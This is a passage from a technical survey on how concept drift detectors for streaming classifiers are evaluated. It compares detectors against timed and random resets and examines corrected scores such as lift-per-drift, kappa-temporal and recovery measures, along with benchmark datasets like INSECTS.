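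The timer's clearest wins were on Electricity and Forest Covertype. Forest Covertype is an odd choice for testing drift detectors because it has no time dimension. It lists 581,012 patches of Colorado forest, each 30 metres square, in geographical order, and the task is to predict the type of tree cover. Neighbouring patches usually have the same cover, so predicting the same label as the previous patch is right about 95% of the time.

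*McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017), which introduces a new family of detectors, reports the same pattern among real detectors, that more alarms usually meant higher accuracy. According to the paper, this happens because the classifier learns between two closely spaced alarms from a short stretch in which almost every example has the same label. The new detectors scored well, but the paper makes no strong claim from accuracy alone because the drift locations are unknown and the labels depend on each other.

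Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, made the comparison on more streams. Their random trigger restarts a Hoeffding tree with probability p after each training example. They tried a range of values for p, averaged over 30 runs, and reported the best value for each stream. They also tested Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble of 30 Hoeffding trees that uses ADWIN to decide when to replace its worst tree, and then ran the same ensemble with the random trigger in ADWIN's place. The first two streams in the table are artificial and have known drifts:

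| Stream | Best p | Tree, no resets | Repeat last label | Tree, random resets | Tree, DDM | Ensemble, ADWIN | Ensemble, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | 1% | 86.18 | 62.00 | 94.68 | 99.60 | 97.74 | 97.68 |
| Moving Hyperplane | 0% | 87.06 | 49.93 | 87.06 | 91.76 | 93.28 | 89.23 |
| Electricity | 1% | 79.20 | 85.33 | 83.23 | 85.41 | 89.80 | 89.96 |
| Forest Covertype | 3% | 80.31 | 95.06 | 86.94 | 87.35 | 91.70 | 87.88 |
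| Nebraska Weather | 0% | 73.43 | 68.02 | 73.43 | 73.64 | 78.11 | 78.47 |
| Airlines | 0% | 65.08 | 58.05 | 65.08 | 65.28 | 63.14 | 64.62 |
| Pokerhand | 4% | 76.06 | 74.54 | 78.45 | 72.74 | 87.60 | 79.61 |

On Electricity, the ensemble scored 89.80% with ADWIN and 89.96% with random detections instead. A tester who compared only the ADWIN ensemble with a single tree would have seen a gain of more than ten points and might have credited it to drift detection. But the ensemble did about as well without ADWIN, so the gain came from having 30 trees. On Pokerhand, DDM did worse than never resetting.

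But detectors sometimes beat the random trigger. DDM beat the best random trigger by about five points on both artificial streams, which contain real drift. On Pokerhand, the ensemble scored 87.60% with ADWIN and 79.61% with the random trigger.

It is hard to tell how much ADWIN's timing contributed to that last result. Almeida and colleagues chose p for a single tree and then reused it for the ensemble. On Pokerhand, p is 4%, so the random version replaced a tree about every 25 examples. If ADWIN fired less often, its advantage could come from keeping trees longer, but they don't report how often it fired. On Nebraska Weather and Airlines, the best p was 0%. If they used that value as stated, the "random" ensemble never fired, so an ensemble with no detector matched or beat ADWIN there. They also picked p by its accuracy on the same data they report, which slightly favours the random trigger.

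Almeida and colleagues conclude that several popular real datasets can't show whether DDM or Leveraging Bagging handles drift. They don't conclude that either method fails, and the results on artificial streams suggest that both can handle drift.

### Timed resets on eleven streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the widest of these comparisons, on 11 real or partly real streams. They paired naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree with DDM, ADWIN, IBDD and two versions of D3, and also reset each classifier on a timer. The timer usually fired every 60 examples. For three streams they set it from knowledge of the data, such as 120 examples to cover a season of weather records. The detectors all ran with default settings. These are some of the accuracies for naive Bayes, in per cent, with the version of D3 that uses a Hoeffding tree to tell old inputs from new ones:

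| Stream | Repeat last label | Never reset | Timer | DDM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8 | 76.3 | 86.3 | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| Forest Covertype | 91.4 | 56.6 | 81.5 | 79.3 | 76.2 |
| Ozone | 90.2 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| Rialto | 0.0 | 18.8 | 34.9 | 25.0 | 37.9 |
| INSECTS-Abrupt | 25.0 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 61.2 | 63.7 |
| INSECTS-Incremental | 15.9 | 46.5 | 39.2 | 52.5 | 52.4 |

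The timer beat DDM on nine of the 11 streams with naive Bayes, but on only four with the Hoeffding tree. On Luxembourg, a stream of 1,901 examples, the tree scored 90.2% with DDM and 64.0% with a reset every 32 examples. This version of D3 beat the timer on seven streams with either classifier. Whether a timer beats a drift detector therefore depends on the detector, the classifier and the stream.

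The two INSECTS streams fit the temporal-dependence explanation. Their labels hardly depend on the previous ones (with six equally common classes, guessing would score about 17%), and 60 examples are very few for learning six classes from 33 inputs. Even here, DDM's 13-point lead over the timer on INSECTS-Incremental overstates what DDM achieved. DDM raised naive Bayes's accuracy by six points, from 46.5% to 52.5%. The rest of the gap exists because the timer lowered accuracy, and a slower timer might have lowered it less.

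Temporal dependence in the labels is enough to make a timer do well, but it isn't the only possible reason. In Rialto, consecutive labels are never the same, so predicting the previous label scores 0%, yet timed resets nearly double the accuracy of naive Bayes. Something else must make recent examples more useful there, perhaps constant drift or inputs that resemble their neighbours.

A tester should also check the accuracy of always predicting the majority label. On Ozone, the timer raised naive Bayes's accuracy from 73.8% to 91.9%, which is still below the 92.3% from that baseline. Gower-Winter and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much better a classifier does than random guessing with the same label frequencies. On Ozone, the timer beat DDM and DDM beat ADWIN by accuracy, but their order by kappa is the opposite.

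Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier often matters more than dealing with drift. Their main evidence comes from two random forests that retrain at intervals without a detector, one on the latest batch of examples and the other on all examples so far. They compared these with the adaptive random forest, which has built-in detectors, and the aggregated Mondrian forest, which doesn't. Both of these adaptive forests normally learn from every example as it arrives. When they were restricted to the same update intervals as the retrained forests, one of the two retrained forests had the best accuracy on every stream. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore ask what a drift detector is for if keeping the data and retraining works best.

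These results show that high downstream accuracy doesn't require drift detection, so high accuracy can't be evidence of drift detection. They don't show that detectors are useless to someone with a good classifier, because none of the retrained forests ran with a detector attached. Retraining on recent data won on Electricity and both INSECTS streams, while retraining on everything won on the other eight, so an operator has to know which kind of stream they have. A detector might help with that, but trying both forests on the first few thousand labels might work as well.

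The experiment also does not control how often each detector fires. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that detectors that fire more often tend to score better, up to a point. Without knowing how often each detector fired, readers cannot tell whether D3 beat the timer by choosing better moments to reset or by resetting at a better rate.

### Testing a detector against trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a rule that ignores the evidence a monitor should use. These experiments suggest running five of them alongside any detector that a tester wants to score by downstream accuracy:

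- the same classifier with no resets
- the same classifier with resets on a timer
- the same classifier with resets at random
- repeating the last label
- predicting the most common label so far

The last two need no classifier and take almost no time to run. MOA's *temporal dependency in classification* describes how this widely used data-stream toolkit supports them, including with a ready-made classifier that repeats the last label. Almeida and colleagues also recommend testing a classifier that trains on the first 10% of the stream and then stops learning. If its accuracy stays steady, the stream may contain little drift that matters.

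The timer and the random trigger should fire as often as the detector does. If a detector raises 150 alarms on the 45,312 electricity records, or one per 302 records, the timer should fire every 302 records. A random trigger that can fire at any time needs a probability of 150/45,312, or 0.33%, per record. DDM can't fire until it has processed 30 examples after a reset, and the random trigger should have the same restriction. If it then fires with probability p on each record from the 30th onward, its average gap is 29 + 1/p records, so p has to be 1/273, or 0.37%, for the gap to average 302.

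An even closer baseline shuffles the gaps between the detector's own alarms and resets the classifier at the resulting times. This preserves the number of alarms and the mix of long and short gaps, and changes only the alarms' timing. The new classifier should also start with the same amount of data in every run. DDM trains its replacement on the examples since its warning, so a baseline that starts with no data would score worse for a reason unrelated to timing.

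Matching the rate tests whether the detector's timing is any good. It doesn't test whether the detector is worth using, because a timer at some other rate might do better still. For that, the tester should also tune the timer, on an early part of the stream that doesn't count towards the score. (Corrected scores such as lift-per-drift, which divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms, try to handle the rate by arithmetic instead, but Lukats, in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, found problems with that one.)

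A random baseline needs enough runs to show what scores chance alone can produce. If b out of m random runs score at least as well as the detector, then (b + 1)/(m + 1) is a p-value for the hypothesis that the detector's timing is no better than chance. With the 30 runs that Almeida and colleagues used, the p-value can't go below 1/31, or 3.2%. Thirty runs are barely enough for one detector on one stream, and too few for a table of ten detectors. With 99 runs the p-value can reach 1%, and with 999 runs 0.1%. A timer has no random seed, but the tester can start it at different points in the stream. If the classifier is itself random, the detector needs repeated runs too. More runs don't make up for having only one stream, because they all share its peculiarities.

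A tester can also reduce the advantage of needless resets by giving the classifier the previous label as an extra input, as Žliobaitė and colleagues propose for improving predictions. The classifier can then use the temporal dependence directly and has less to gain from forgetting. Delaying the labels can also reduce the advantage. Almeida and colleagues point out that immediate labels are unrealistic for many of these datasets, since surveyors would not record a forest patch's tree cover right after a model predicted it. On the made-up stream, if the newest available label were ten steps old, repeating it would be correct 51% of the time instead of 85%. On the electricity data, the daily cycle would probably preserve some of the advantage.

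If a detector beats random resets at the same rate, its alarms came at better moments for that classifier, but they may still be false. On the made-up stream, which never drifts, a detector that fires whenever the label switches would fire on 15% of examples, and every alarm would be false. The majority-vote learner would then remember only the current run of identical labels and score 85%, while random resets at the same rate would score a little over 70%. Repeating the last label also scores 85%, so a tester who included that baseline would see that the detector had added nothing.

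If a detector only ties with random resets, accuracy on that stream can't distinguish it from chance, though it may still be a good detector. STAGGER has two abrupt drifts, one every 2,000 examples, and DDM beat random resets on it by five points when the classifier was a single tree. With Leveraging Bagging, ADWIN and the random trigger were within 0.1 points of each other on the same stream, so the ensemble handled the drifts almost equally well with either trigger.

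Matching the accuracy of the best-tuned timer can count in a detector's favour if the detector resets the model less often. Komorniczak notes that each unnecessary rebuild uses computing time and may require new labels. Testers should therefore report the number of resets alongside the accuracy, especially where a person has to supply the labels.

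## Whether accuracy, or a corrected version of it, tracks detection quality

Comparing a detector with random resets shows whether its alarms helped one classifier on one stream. Ranking detectors by downstream accuracy assumes more broadly that better detectors generally produce more accurate classifiers. Bifet and colleagues called classification performance a poor proxy in 2013. Later work shows more precisely where the assumption fails, and several researchers have proposed corrected scores.

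### Drift that leaves accuracy unchanged

Suppose each input is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each label is A or B. The classifier can only choose a cut-off and predict A for numbers below it and B for the rest. In the first half of the stream, 1 to 5 have label A and 6 to 10 have label B, except that 2 has label B. In the second half, the labels of 2 and 9 both change to A.

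The best cut-off is 6 in both halves, and it is wrong on one example in ten. A fifth of the examples change label between the halves, which is real drift, but accuracy stays at 90%. DDM and ADWIN would receive random errors at a rate of 10% before and after the change, so no amount of data would help them detect it. A detector that fired at exactly the right moment would not improve downstream accuracy, because the new classifier would learn the same cut-off. Accuracy would probably drop slightly during relearning, so a detector that never fired would score higher. A decision tree that had learned all ten labels, however, would fall from 100% to 80% accuracy after the same drift.

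Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues prove in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) that, for every type of yes/no classifier with limited flexibility, real drift can occur without changing the best classifier or its error rate. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points on which the classifiers can produce every possible labelling. For cut-offs, d is 1. The result holds on any set of more than 4(d + 1) inputs.

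The proof is by counting. Nine input values can be labelled in 2⁹ = 512 ways. A cut-off can split them in only ten ways and make between 0 and 9 errors, so there are at most 100 combinations of best cut-off and number of errors. At least two labellings must therefore have the same best cut-off and the same number of errors, and a stream that switches from one to the other has the required drift.

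Errors can also rise without real drift. Suppose an input of 1 always has label B and an input of 2 always has label A, but the first half of the stream contains only 1s and the second half only 2s. A classifier that learned in the first half to predict B for any input of 1 or more is wrong on every example in the second half. The rule linking inputs to labels never changed, so an alarm is false if the tester is looking for real drift. But the operator still needs to retrain the classifier, because a new cut-off would fit the second half perfectly.

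Hinder and colleagues call a detector universal if, given enough data, it raises correct alarms with high probability on any stream. Universal detectors exist for changes in the inputs, or in the inputs and labels together, but Hinder and colleagues conclude that none exists for real drift. The counting proof alone doesn't establish this, since a tester with nine input values could tabulate the labels for each value and see the change. To support the broader claim, they show that the absence of real drift means the label is independent of time once the inputs are known, then cite a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that no useful test for this kind of independence works in general.

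The theorem does not rule out a detector that works on the streams an operator is likely to have. Tests exist for data that meet certain assumptions, such as following Gaussian distributions. In the paper's experiments, results varied widely from stream to stream. With the same rule-based classifier, the KSWIN detector had a mean F1 of 0.99 on STAGGER and 0.00 on SEA. DDM with a nearest-neighbour classifier nearly always flagged the one real drift in streams built from the electricity data, but it also raised alarms in an average of 5.4 of the 7 segments without drift.

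*Early concept drift detection via prediction uncertainty* proposes a signal that can change while the error rate stays the same. Downstream accuracy would be a poor test of such a detector, since detecting the drifts it is designed to find may not improve accuracy.

### A simulation with random alarms

Komorniczak measured how closely accuracy follows the direct metrics on artificial streams. Each stream had 500 chunks of 200 examples, and a simulated detector raised alarms at random. A classifier trained on the first chunk stayed unchanged until an alarm, when a newly trained classifier replaced it. The main experiment used 500 streams from the OWDSG generator, each with 3 to 25 abrupt drifts, and five classifiers: naive Bayes, a decision tree, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine and a small neural network.

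The pattern was similar for all five. Accuracy was most closely related to the share of missed drifts, and was higher when the detector missed fewer. Its relations with the other metrics were weaker, and higher accuracy went with more false alarms and higher values of D1, D2 and R, all of which indicate worse detection. Komorniczak also selected the best single predictor of each metric, and it was never accuracy.

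The relation with false alarms may come largely from the set-up. Since the classifiers don't learn between alarms, a false alarm replaces one classifier with another that has presumably seen about as much data from the same concept. This doesn't lower accuracy on average, while extra alarms shorten the wait for a new classifier after a real drift. A false alarm can do more harm to a classifier that learns continuously. Hinder and colleagues reset three such learners at fixed intervals on shuffled streams of 1,000 examples without drift, and found that accuracy fell as resets became more frequent. Nearly all learners levelled off about 200 examples after a reset, so an occasional false alarm should have little effect on accuracy even for them.

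The false-alarm results are also inconsistent. Komorniczak defines the false alarm rate as 1/MTFA, where MTFA is the mean time between false alarms, but reports that both rise with accuracy. Rank correlations computed on the same streams could not both be positive, because taking the inverse reverses the order. Perhaps the two calculations covered different streams, since MTFA is undefined with fewer than two false alarms. The finding about missed drifts does not have this problem.

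Another odd result is that D2, the average distance from a drift to the nearest alarm, rises with accuracy, possibly because the correlations combine streams with different numbers of drifts. A stream with few drifts stays longer on its first concept, for which the classifier is right, and its drifts and alarms are further apart. Accuracy and D2 would then both be high without either causing the other.

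A bigger limitation is that Komorniczak tied the alarm rate to the number of drifts. With 25 drifts, the detector had a 5% chance of firing on each chunk. If the drifts are 20 chunks apart, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing a given drift and raises about 25 alarms in total, usually between 15 and 35. The simulation therefore includes no detectors that fire constantly or hardly ever, although real detectors do both.

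These correlations show how the chance timing of random alarms affects accuracy when the alarm rate is roughly right. They don't show whether ranking real detectors by accuracy would put them in the right order, which is what a tester needs to know. The relation might be stronger for real detectors that monitor the classifier's errors, because they fire more readily after drifts that hurt the classifier. It could be weaker on real streams with strong temporal dependence, where needless resets improve accuracy. Komorniczak acknowledges both the tied alarm rate and the lack of real data.

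### When the generator determines the answer

In another experiment, Komorniczak used naive Bayes on seven generators and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. The correlations with the direct metrics were fairly clear for Hyperplane, RandomRBF, StreamLearn and OWDSG, but nearly disappeared for SEA, Sine and AGRAWAL.

Komorniczak explains that drifts from the Sine and AGRAWAL generators hardly changed the classifier's accuracy, and that drifts from SEA changed it less visibly than those from the other four generators. If missing a drift doesn't lower accuracy, accuracy can't show that the detector missed it. This agrees with the theory, and it means that a tester could make downstream accuracy look like a good or a bad proxy by choosing the generator.

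A simpler explanation for the near-zero correlations on Sine and AGRAWAL is that the data may never have drifted. Komorniczak created the intended drifts by restarting the generator with a new random seed, but in common versions of these generators, the seed only determines which examples appear. A separate setting determines the rule that assigns labels. If that rule stayed the same, the streams contained no drift.

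The speed of the drift also affects how accuracy relates to detection quality. On StreamLearn streams, later detection was more closely associated with higher accuracy for gradual or incremental drifts than for abrupt ones. A classifier trained during a slow transition learns from a mixture of concepts or from a temporary one, so an alarm near the end of the transition can lead to a better classifier than an early alarm. Several alarms during one transition can also help the classifier, although most direct metrics penalise them.

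### Lift-per-drift

Anderson, Koh and Dobbie, in *Lift-Per-Drift* (2018), proposed lift-per-drift (lpd) to correct for the advantage of frequent resets:

lpd = (acc_d − acc_∅) / n.

Here acc_d is the accuracy with the detector, acc_∅ the accuracy without one, and n the number of alarms. With no alarms, lpd is 0. A more general version has a parameter r between 0 and 1,

lpd_r = (acc_d − acc_∅)(1 − r) / (1 − rⁿ),

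which approaches the simple version as r approaches 1.

Suppose a classifier scores 70% without resets on a stream with two drifts. A detector that fires rarely finds one drift and misses the other, raising accuracy to 76%. A perfect detector finds both and raises it to 80%. A timer that fires 100 times benefits from temporal dependence and raises it to 84%. These accuracies are invented but plausible given the results on the electricity data.

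| Trigger | Alarms | Accuracy | lpd | lpd, r = 0.9 | lpd, r = 0.6 | lpd, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare detector | 1 | 76% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Perfect detector | 2 | 80% | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Timer | 100 | 84% | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The simple version puts the timer last, as intended, but it also ranks the rare detector above the perfect one. An extra alarm raises lpd only if it adds more accuracy than the earlier alarms did on average. The second drift reduced the classifier's accuracy less than the first, so finding it lowers the score.

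Changing r doesn't solve this. At 0.6, the perfect detector ranks first, but at 0.5 the timer does, because the penalty for further alarms levels off. A tester would need to know the drift dates to tell which value gives the right ranking.

Lpd is also misleading when resets reduce accuracy. If one needless alarm lowers accuracy by five percentage points, lpd is −0.05. If 50 needless alarms lower it by the same five points in total, lpd is −0.001, which looks much better.

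### Seven detectors on eleven real streams

Lukats compared accuracy, lpd and MTR, the mean time ratio, on eleven streams, five from INSECTS and six others, including Electricity and Rialto. The comparison used seven detectors that read only the inputs, each run with a range of settings. Lukats removed runs with no alarms or perfectly regular alarms, since neither requires any detection. Accuracy and lpd were computed from a Hoeffding tree that restarted at each alarm.

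Only INSECTS-Abrupt, which has five drifts, had the dates and stable stretches needed to compute MTR. The table shows each detector's best values on that dataset. Values in the same row may come from different settings, but the last column always comes from the run with the best MTR.

| Detector | Best accuracy | Best lpd | Best MTR | Drifts missed at best MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBDD | 66.6% | 0.022 | 7.0 | 40% |
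| BNDM | 66.5% | 0.017 | 33.7 | 0% |
| CSDDM | 66.4% | 0.008 | 10.6 | 0% |
| UDetect | 65.7% | 0.006 | 4.7 | 20% |
| D3 | 65.6% | 0.036 | 104.6 | 60% |
| SPLL | 65.6% | 0.039 | 31.2 | 20% |
| OCDD | 65.4% | 0.009 | 7.9 | 20% |

IBDD ranks first by accuracy and sixth by MTR, but the best and worst accuracies differ by only 1.2 percentage points. D3 ranks joint fifth by accuracy and first by MTR, and SPLL ranks first by lpd.

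The detectors' ranking by lpd is closer to their ranking by MTR (rank correlation about 0.6) than their ranking by accuracy is (about −0.2). This is weak evidence because there are only seven detectors, and lpd and MTR may agree partly because both favour detectors that seldom fire. In its best run by MTR, D3 missed three of the five drifts, while BNDM missed none but had less than a third of D3's MTR. D3's false alarms were about 20,700 examples apart, and BNDM's were about 4,900 apart.

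(D3's score may also come from a single run. Lukats ran it with five random seeds and reports no variation in MTR or MTFA, but considerable variation in detection delay. This would happen if only one of the five runs had the two false alarms that MTR requires. Still, seven settings of D3 had a higher MTR than any other detector.)

Across the eleven streams, IBDD had the highest accuracy on five, more than any other detector, but never the highest lpd. Lukats attributes its accuracy to frequent alarms, which are possible because it can fire again immediately after a reset, while the other detectors must first collect new data. BNDM and CSDDM had the highest accuracy on two streams each and also never had the highest lpd. D3 and SPLL each had the highest lpd on four streams.

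### What Lukats found wrong with the corrected scores

Lukats found that lpd stops frequent alarms from inflating the score but creates the opposite bias. On every real stream, lpd tended to rise as the number of alarms fell. Accuracy and lpd were negatively correlated on seven of the eleven streams. Lukats therefore considers lpd comparable only between detectors with similar numbers of alarms. The best performers rarely had similar numbers.

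On INSECTS-Incremental, a stream of 57,018 examples that drifts throughout, D3 had the highest lpd, at 0.363, even though at least some of its runs must have raised just one alarm. Reaching that lpd with two alarms would require an accuracy gain of about 73 percentage points, but no detector's accuracy exceeded 57.2% on that stream.

The choice of baseline probably made the bias stronger. Lukats took acc_∅ from a classifier that stopped learning after the first 1,000 examples, while the classifier with the detector learned continuously. The gain therefore includes the benefit of learning from the rest of the stream, which is unrelated to the detector. The score includes all of that benefit if the detector raises one alarm, but only a hundredth of it if the detector raises 100. Comparing against a classifier that keeps learning without resets would avoid this, but the invented example above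 used such a baseline and lpd was still higher for the detector that raised fewer alarms.

MTR also can't be calculated for a detector that raises fewer than two false alarms. On WaveformDrift2, an artificial stream that Lukats built with 30 abrupt drifts, SPLL detected every drift after 6 examples on average but had no MTR because it raised too few false alarms. IBDD had the highest MTR on that stream. It also detected every drift, but took 11 examples on average and raised false alarms 629 examples apart. Lukats adds that MTR suits only abrupt drifts, since it is unclear which moment of a slow drift an alarm should be matched with.

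Lukats also checked whether accuracy tracked MTR across each detector's settings. The relation was positive for four detectors and negative for three. The paper labels these figures R², but a squared correlation can't normally be negative, so it is safer to rely only on their signs. For D3 and SPLL, which lead by lpd, settings with higher accuracy tended to have lower MTR, so tuning either detector by downstream accuracy could easily have made its detection worse.

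### Kappa-temporal

Kappa-temporal corrects accuracy for the ease of predicting labels that tend to repeat. Bifet and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind in 2013. If p is the classifier's accuracy and p_per the accuracy of repeating the last label, then

κ_per = (p − p_per) / (1 − p_per).

Kappa-temporal is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one that is only as accurate as repeating the previous label, and negative for one that is less accurate. On the electricity data, the accuracies that Gower-Winter and colleagues reported for naive Bayes correspond to kappa-temporal values of −0.16 with DDM and 0.10 with a timer. Naive Bayes with DDM therefore does worse than a rule that ignores the inputs, and with a timer it does only slightly better.

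The timer still beats DDM on kappa-temporal. On any one stream, p_per is the same for every detector, so kappa-temporal always ranks detectors in the same order as accuracy. It measures accuracy relative to the p_per baseline, but doesn't reduce the advantage of a detector that fires too often.

Averaging kappa-temporal over streams can also mislead. On Lukats's Outdoor Objects stream, repeating the last label is right about 90% of the time, so each percentage point of accuracy changes kappa-temporal by 0.1. On Rialto, where repetition is never right, kappa-temporal equals accuracy, so a percentage point changes it by only 0.01. An average would therefore depend mostly on streams with strong temporal dependence.

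Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend a combined measure as the main score for classifiers on streams. It is the geometric mean of kappa-temporal and Cohen's kappa, with negative values set to 0:

κ⁺ = √(max(0, κ) × max(0, κ_per)).

A classifier therefore scores above 0 only if it beats both repetition and random guessing. This removes the credit for repeating labels, but it gives all other classifiers the same score of 0. The measure is also meant for classifiers, not detectors.

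### Recovery measures

Average accuracy over a long stream can hide what happens just after a drift. In *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, Shaker and Hüllermeier therefore measure how far a learner's performance falls and how long it takes to recover. They run the same learner on three streams. Streams A and B are stationary, which the tester can ensure by shuffling them. Stream C starts with examples from A and gradually switches to B, so the tester knows when the drift happens.

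Let S_A(t), S_B(t) and S_C(t) be the learner's accuracy on the three streams at time t. The first measure is duration,

(t₂ − t₁) / T,

where t₁ is when S_C drops below 95% of S_A, t₂ is when it climbs back to 95% of S_B, and T is the length of the stream. The second is the maximum performance loss, the largest value over time of

(S(t) − S_C(t)) / S(t), with S(t) = min{S_A(t), S_B(t)}.

They also calculate the accuracy that a suitable classifier could guarantee during the transition. If a share λ of examples still comes from A, and classifiers for A and B reach accuracies α* and β* on their own streams, the better of the two classifiers has an accuracy of at least max{λα*, (1 − λ)β*}. If both reach 90% on their own streams, this guaranteed minimum is 45% at the midpoint. Some loss during a gradual drift may therefore be unavoidable, and a learner with 60% accuracy halfway through has not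 necessarily reacted badly.

Shuffling removes temporal dependence, so the learner gains nothing from runs of identical labels. The measures also separate the response to the drift from performance on the rest of the stream. But they can't be computed for an ordinary recorded stream, where nobody knows when the drift happened or how well the learner would have done without it.

Recovery measures can also make needless resets look good, because their baselines come from the same learner. Suppose a learner with a good detector scores 90% on both stationary streams and falls to 54% during the drift, a loss of 40%. If a timer resets the learner constantly instead, it scores only 75% on the stationary streams and falls to 67.5%, a loss of 10%. It also has a lower level to recover to, so its recovery may be shorter. Testers should therefore report the baselines, S_A and S_B, alongside the recovery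 measures. If a drift never pushes accuracy below the 95% line, there is no recovery to measure, even though a detector should still have found the drift.

### Charging for retraining and labels

A more direct correction subtracts what the alarms cost. With N examples, a charge of c for each reset, and the value of one extra correct prediction as the unit, the net gain is

N × (acc_d − acc_∅) − c × n.

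If the stream in the lpd example has 10,000 examples, the rare detector gains 600 − c, the perfect detector 1,000 − 2c and the timer 1,400 − 100c. The perfect detector comes first whenever c, the cost of a reset, is between about 4 and 400 correct predictions. An operator may well know whether the true cost falls in such a wide range, but no one can estimate lpd's parameter r from any price.

To set c, an operator needs to know how often alarms occur in practice. Cerqueira and colleagues report alarms and false alarms per unit of time for this reason, and note that frequent false alarms reduce trust and cause needless updates. If 1,000 examples arrive per day, the timer's 100 alarms are ten per day. That may be acceptable if retraining is automatic, but not if an engineer has to approve each new model.

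If every retraining requires 200 new labels, the penalty for retraining should account for them. But test-then-train evaluation gives the classifier every label, so a detector can't reduce the number used. To measure how many labels a detector saves, the tester has to withhold them until the detector raises an alarm, which is closer to what Komorniczak's simulation did.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) comes close to such a score. It describes detectors that decide whether to retrain a model, and a reward that depends on whether the decision was right and on the size of the drift. The researchers evaluated the decisions by labelling the new data by hand and measuring how much retraining would improve the model's F1. This also shows how much improvement was missed when a detector did not call for retraining. However, the method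 works on batches with known drift, and testing requires the labelling that the detector was supposed to avoid.

Subtracting a penalty from the score for each reset shows whether acting on the alarms was worthwhile at that penalty, but a false alarm still raises the score if the reset adds more correct predictions than the penalty subtracts.

### The corrections on a stream without drift

Applying the corrections to a stream that never drifts shows which biases they remove. The earlier made-up stream had two labels, inputs that didn't help predict them, and an 85% chance that each label repeated the last. The table below gives approximate scores for 10,000 examples from this stream, using the learner that predicts the majority label since its last reset. The last two columns give the net gain in correct predictions over the silent detector.

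| Detector | Alarms | Accuracy | κ_per | lpd | Net gain, c = 5 | Net gain, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 50.8% | −2.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fires once, halfway | 1 | 51.1% | −2.26 | 0.003 | 25 | −20 |
| Fires when the label switches | 1,500 | 85% | 0 | 0.0002 | −4,100 | −72,000 |
| Fires after every example | 10,000 | 85% | 0 | 0.00003 | −47,000 | −497,000 |

The detector that raises no alarms is the only correct one, but it ranks last by accuracy. Kappa-temporal gives the same ranking, but shows that none of the four does better than repeating the last label. The combined measure κ⁺ is 0 for all four, so it removes the undeserved credit but can't rank the detectors.

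Lpd removes most of the advantage of constant firing, but it ranks the detector with one false alarm first and the silent detector last, because the silent detector's score of 0 is below any positive gain. Adding a penalty for each reset ranks the silent detector first only if the penalty exceeds about 30 correct predictions. With a penalty of 5, the single false alarm still produces a net gain, and a timer with about 60 resets would gain more than 200 correct predictions.

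Recovery measures don't apply to this stream because it has no drift to recover from. On a stream with known drifts, the shuffled data these measures use would remove the advantage that comes from repeated labels, but a tester who knows when the drifts occur can also score the alarms directly. On this stream, all the alarms are false, so counting them is enough.

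## Putting known drifts into real data

A tester who causes a drift knows when it happened, and can score a detector's alarms against that time instead of relying on a classifier's accuracy. The tester can generate a whole stream with a program, record real data while changing the conditions, or alter existing records from some point onward. Each approach makes the test somewhat less realistic.

### Generated streams

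SEA is a typical generator. As Komorniczak describes it, SEA draws three numerical inputs and assigns the label by comparing the sum of two of them with a threshold. The third input doesn't affect the label. Changing the threshold creates a drift. For example, if the two relevant inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the threshold moves from 8 to 9, the examples with sums between 8 and 9 change label, which is 8.5% of the stream. The tester knows when the drift happens, how large it is and which examples it affects, and can produce new versions of the stream by changing the random seed.

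Other generators work similarly. AGRAWAL generates loan applications with nine features and labels each one approved or rejected using one of ten rules. RandomRBF scatters examples around 50 centres and gives each centre a random class. These rules are far simpler than most real ones, so a detector that does well on them may not do well on real data.

A tester can also get almost any result by choosing which streams to use. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) calls this data bias and demonstrates it on real datasets. DDM beat CUSUM in naive Bayes accuracy on one set of three datasets, roughly tied with it on another three, and lost on three more. The risk is greater with generators, which can supply any number of streams to choose from.

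### Mosquitoes in a heated chamber

Souza and colleagues also created INSECTS, the insect recordings that several of the earlier comparisons used. An insect's wings and body cause small variations in the light when it flies through an infrared beam, and the researchers computed 33 features from these variations. Each container held a single species, so they knew the true labels. They kept the containers in chambers for about three months, varied the temperature between 20°C and 40°C, and recorded around a million crossings. Mosquitoes beat their wings at a different rate when the temperature changes, so the same species produces different data.

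They then arranged the recordings by temperature and removed the temperature from the data. INSECTS-Abrupt begins with recordings made at 30°C, jumps to 20°C, then to about 35°C, and jumps three more times. Within each temperature, they sampled recordings at random to remove other sources of drift. The measurements and the effect of temperature are real, but the order is artificial, and Souza and colleagues acknowledge that some people may call the data "semi-real". Such data is scarce, and Haug et al. name only one other real dataset with known drift, TüEyeQ.

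Three features of INSECTS complicate scoring. In the balanced version of INSECTS-Abrupt, the last two drifts are 828 examples apart, so an alarm 1,000 examples after the first could be a late detection of that drift or a prompt detection of the next. Souza and colleagues also varied the class proportions over time, so an alarm between the listed drifts may reflect a real change. Some temporal dependence also remains. In three of the five balanced streams, predicting the previous label is right 38% to 42% of the time, compared with 17% if the order were random.

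INSECTS-Abrupt also can't show whether a detector distinguishes real drift from virtual drift. *What Changed?* measured both at each of the five drifts and found that the inputs and their relation to the labels always changed together.

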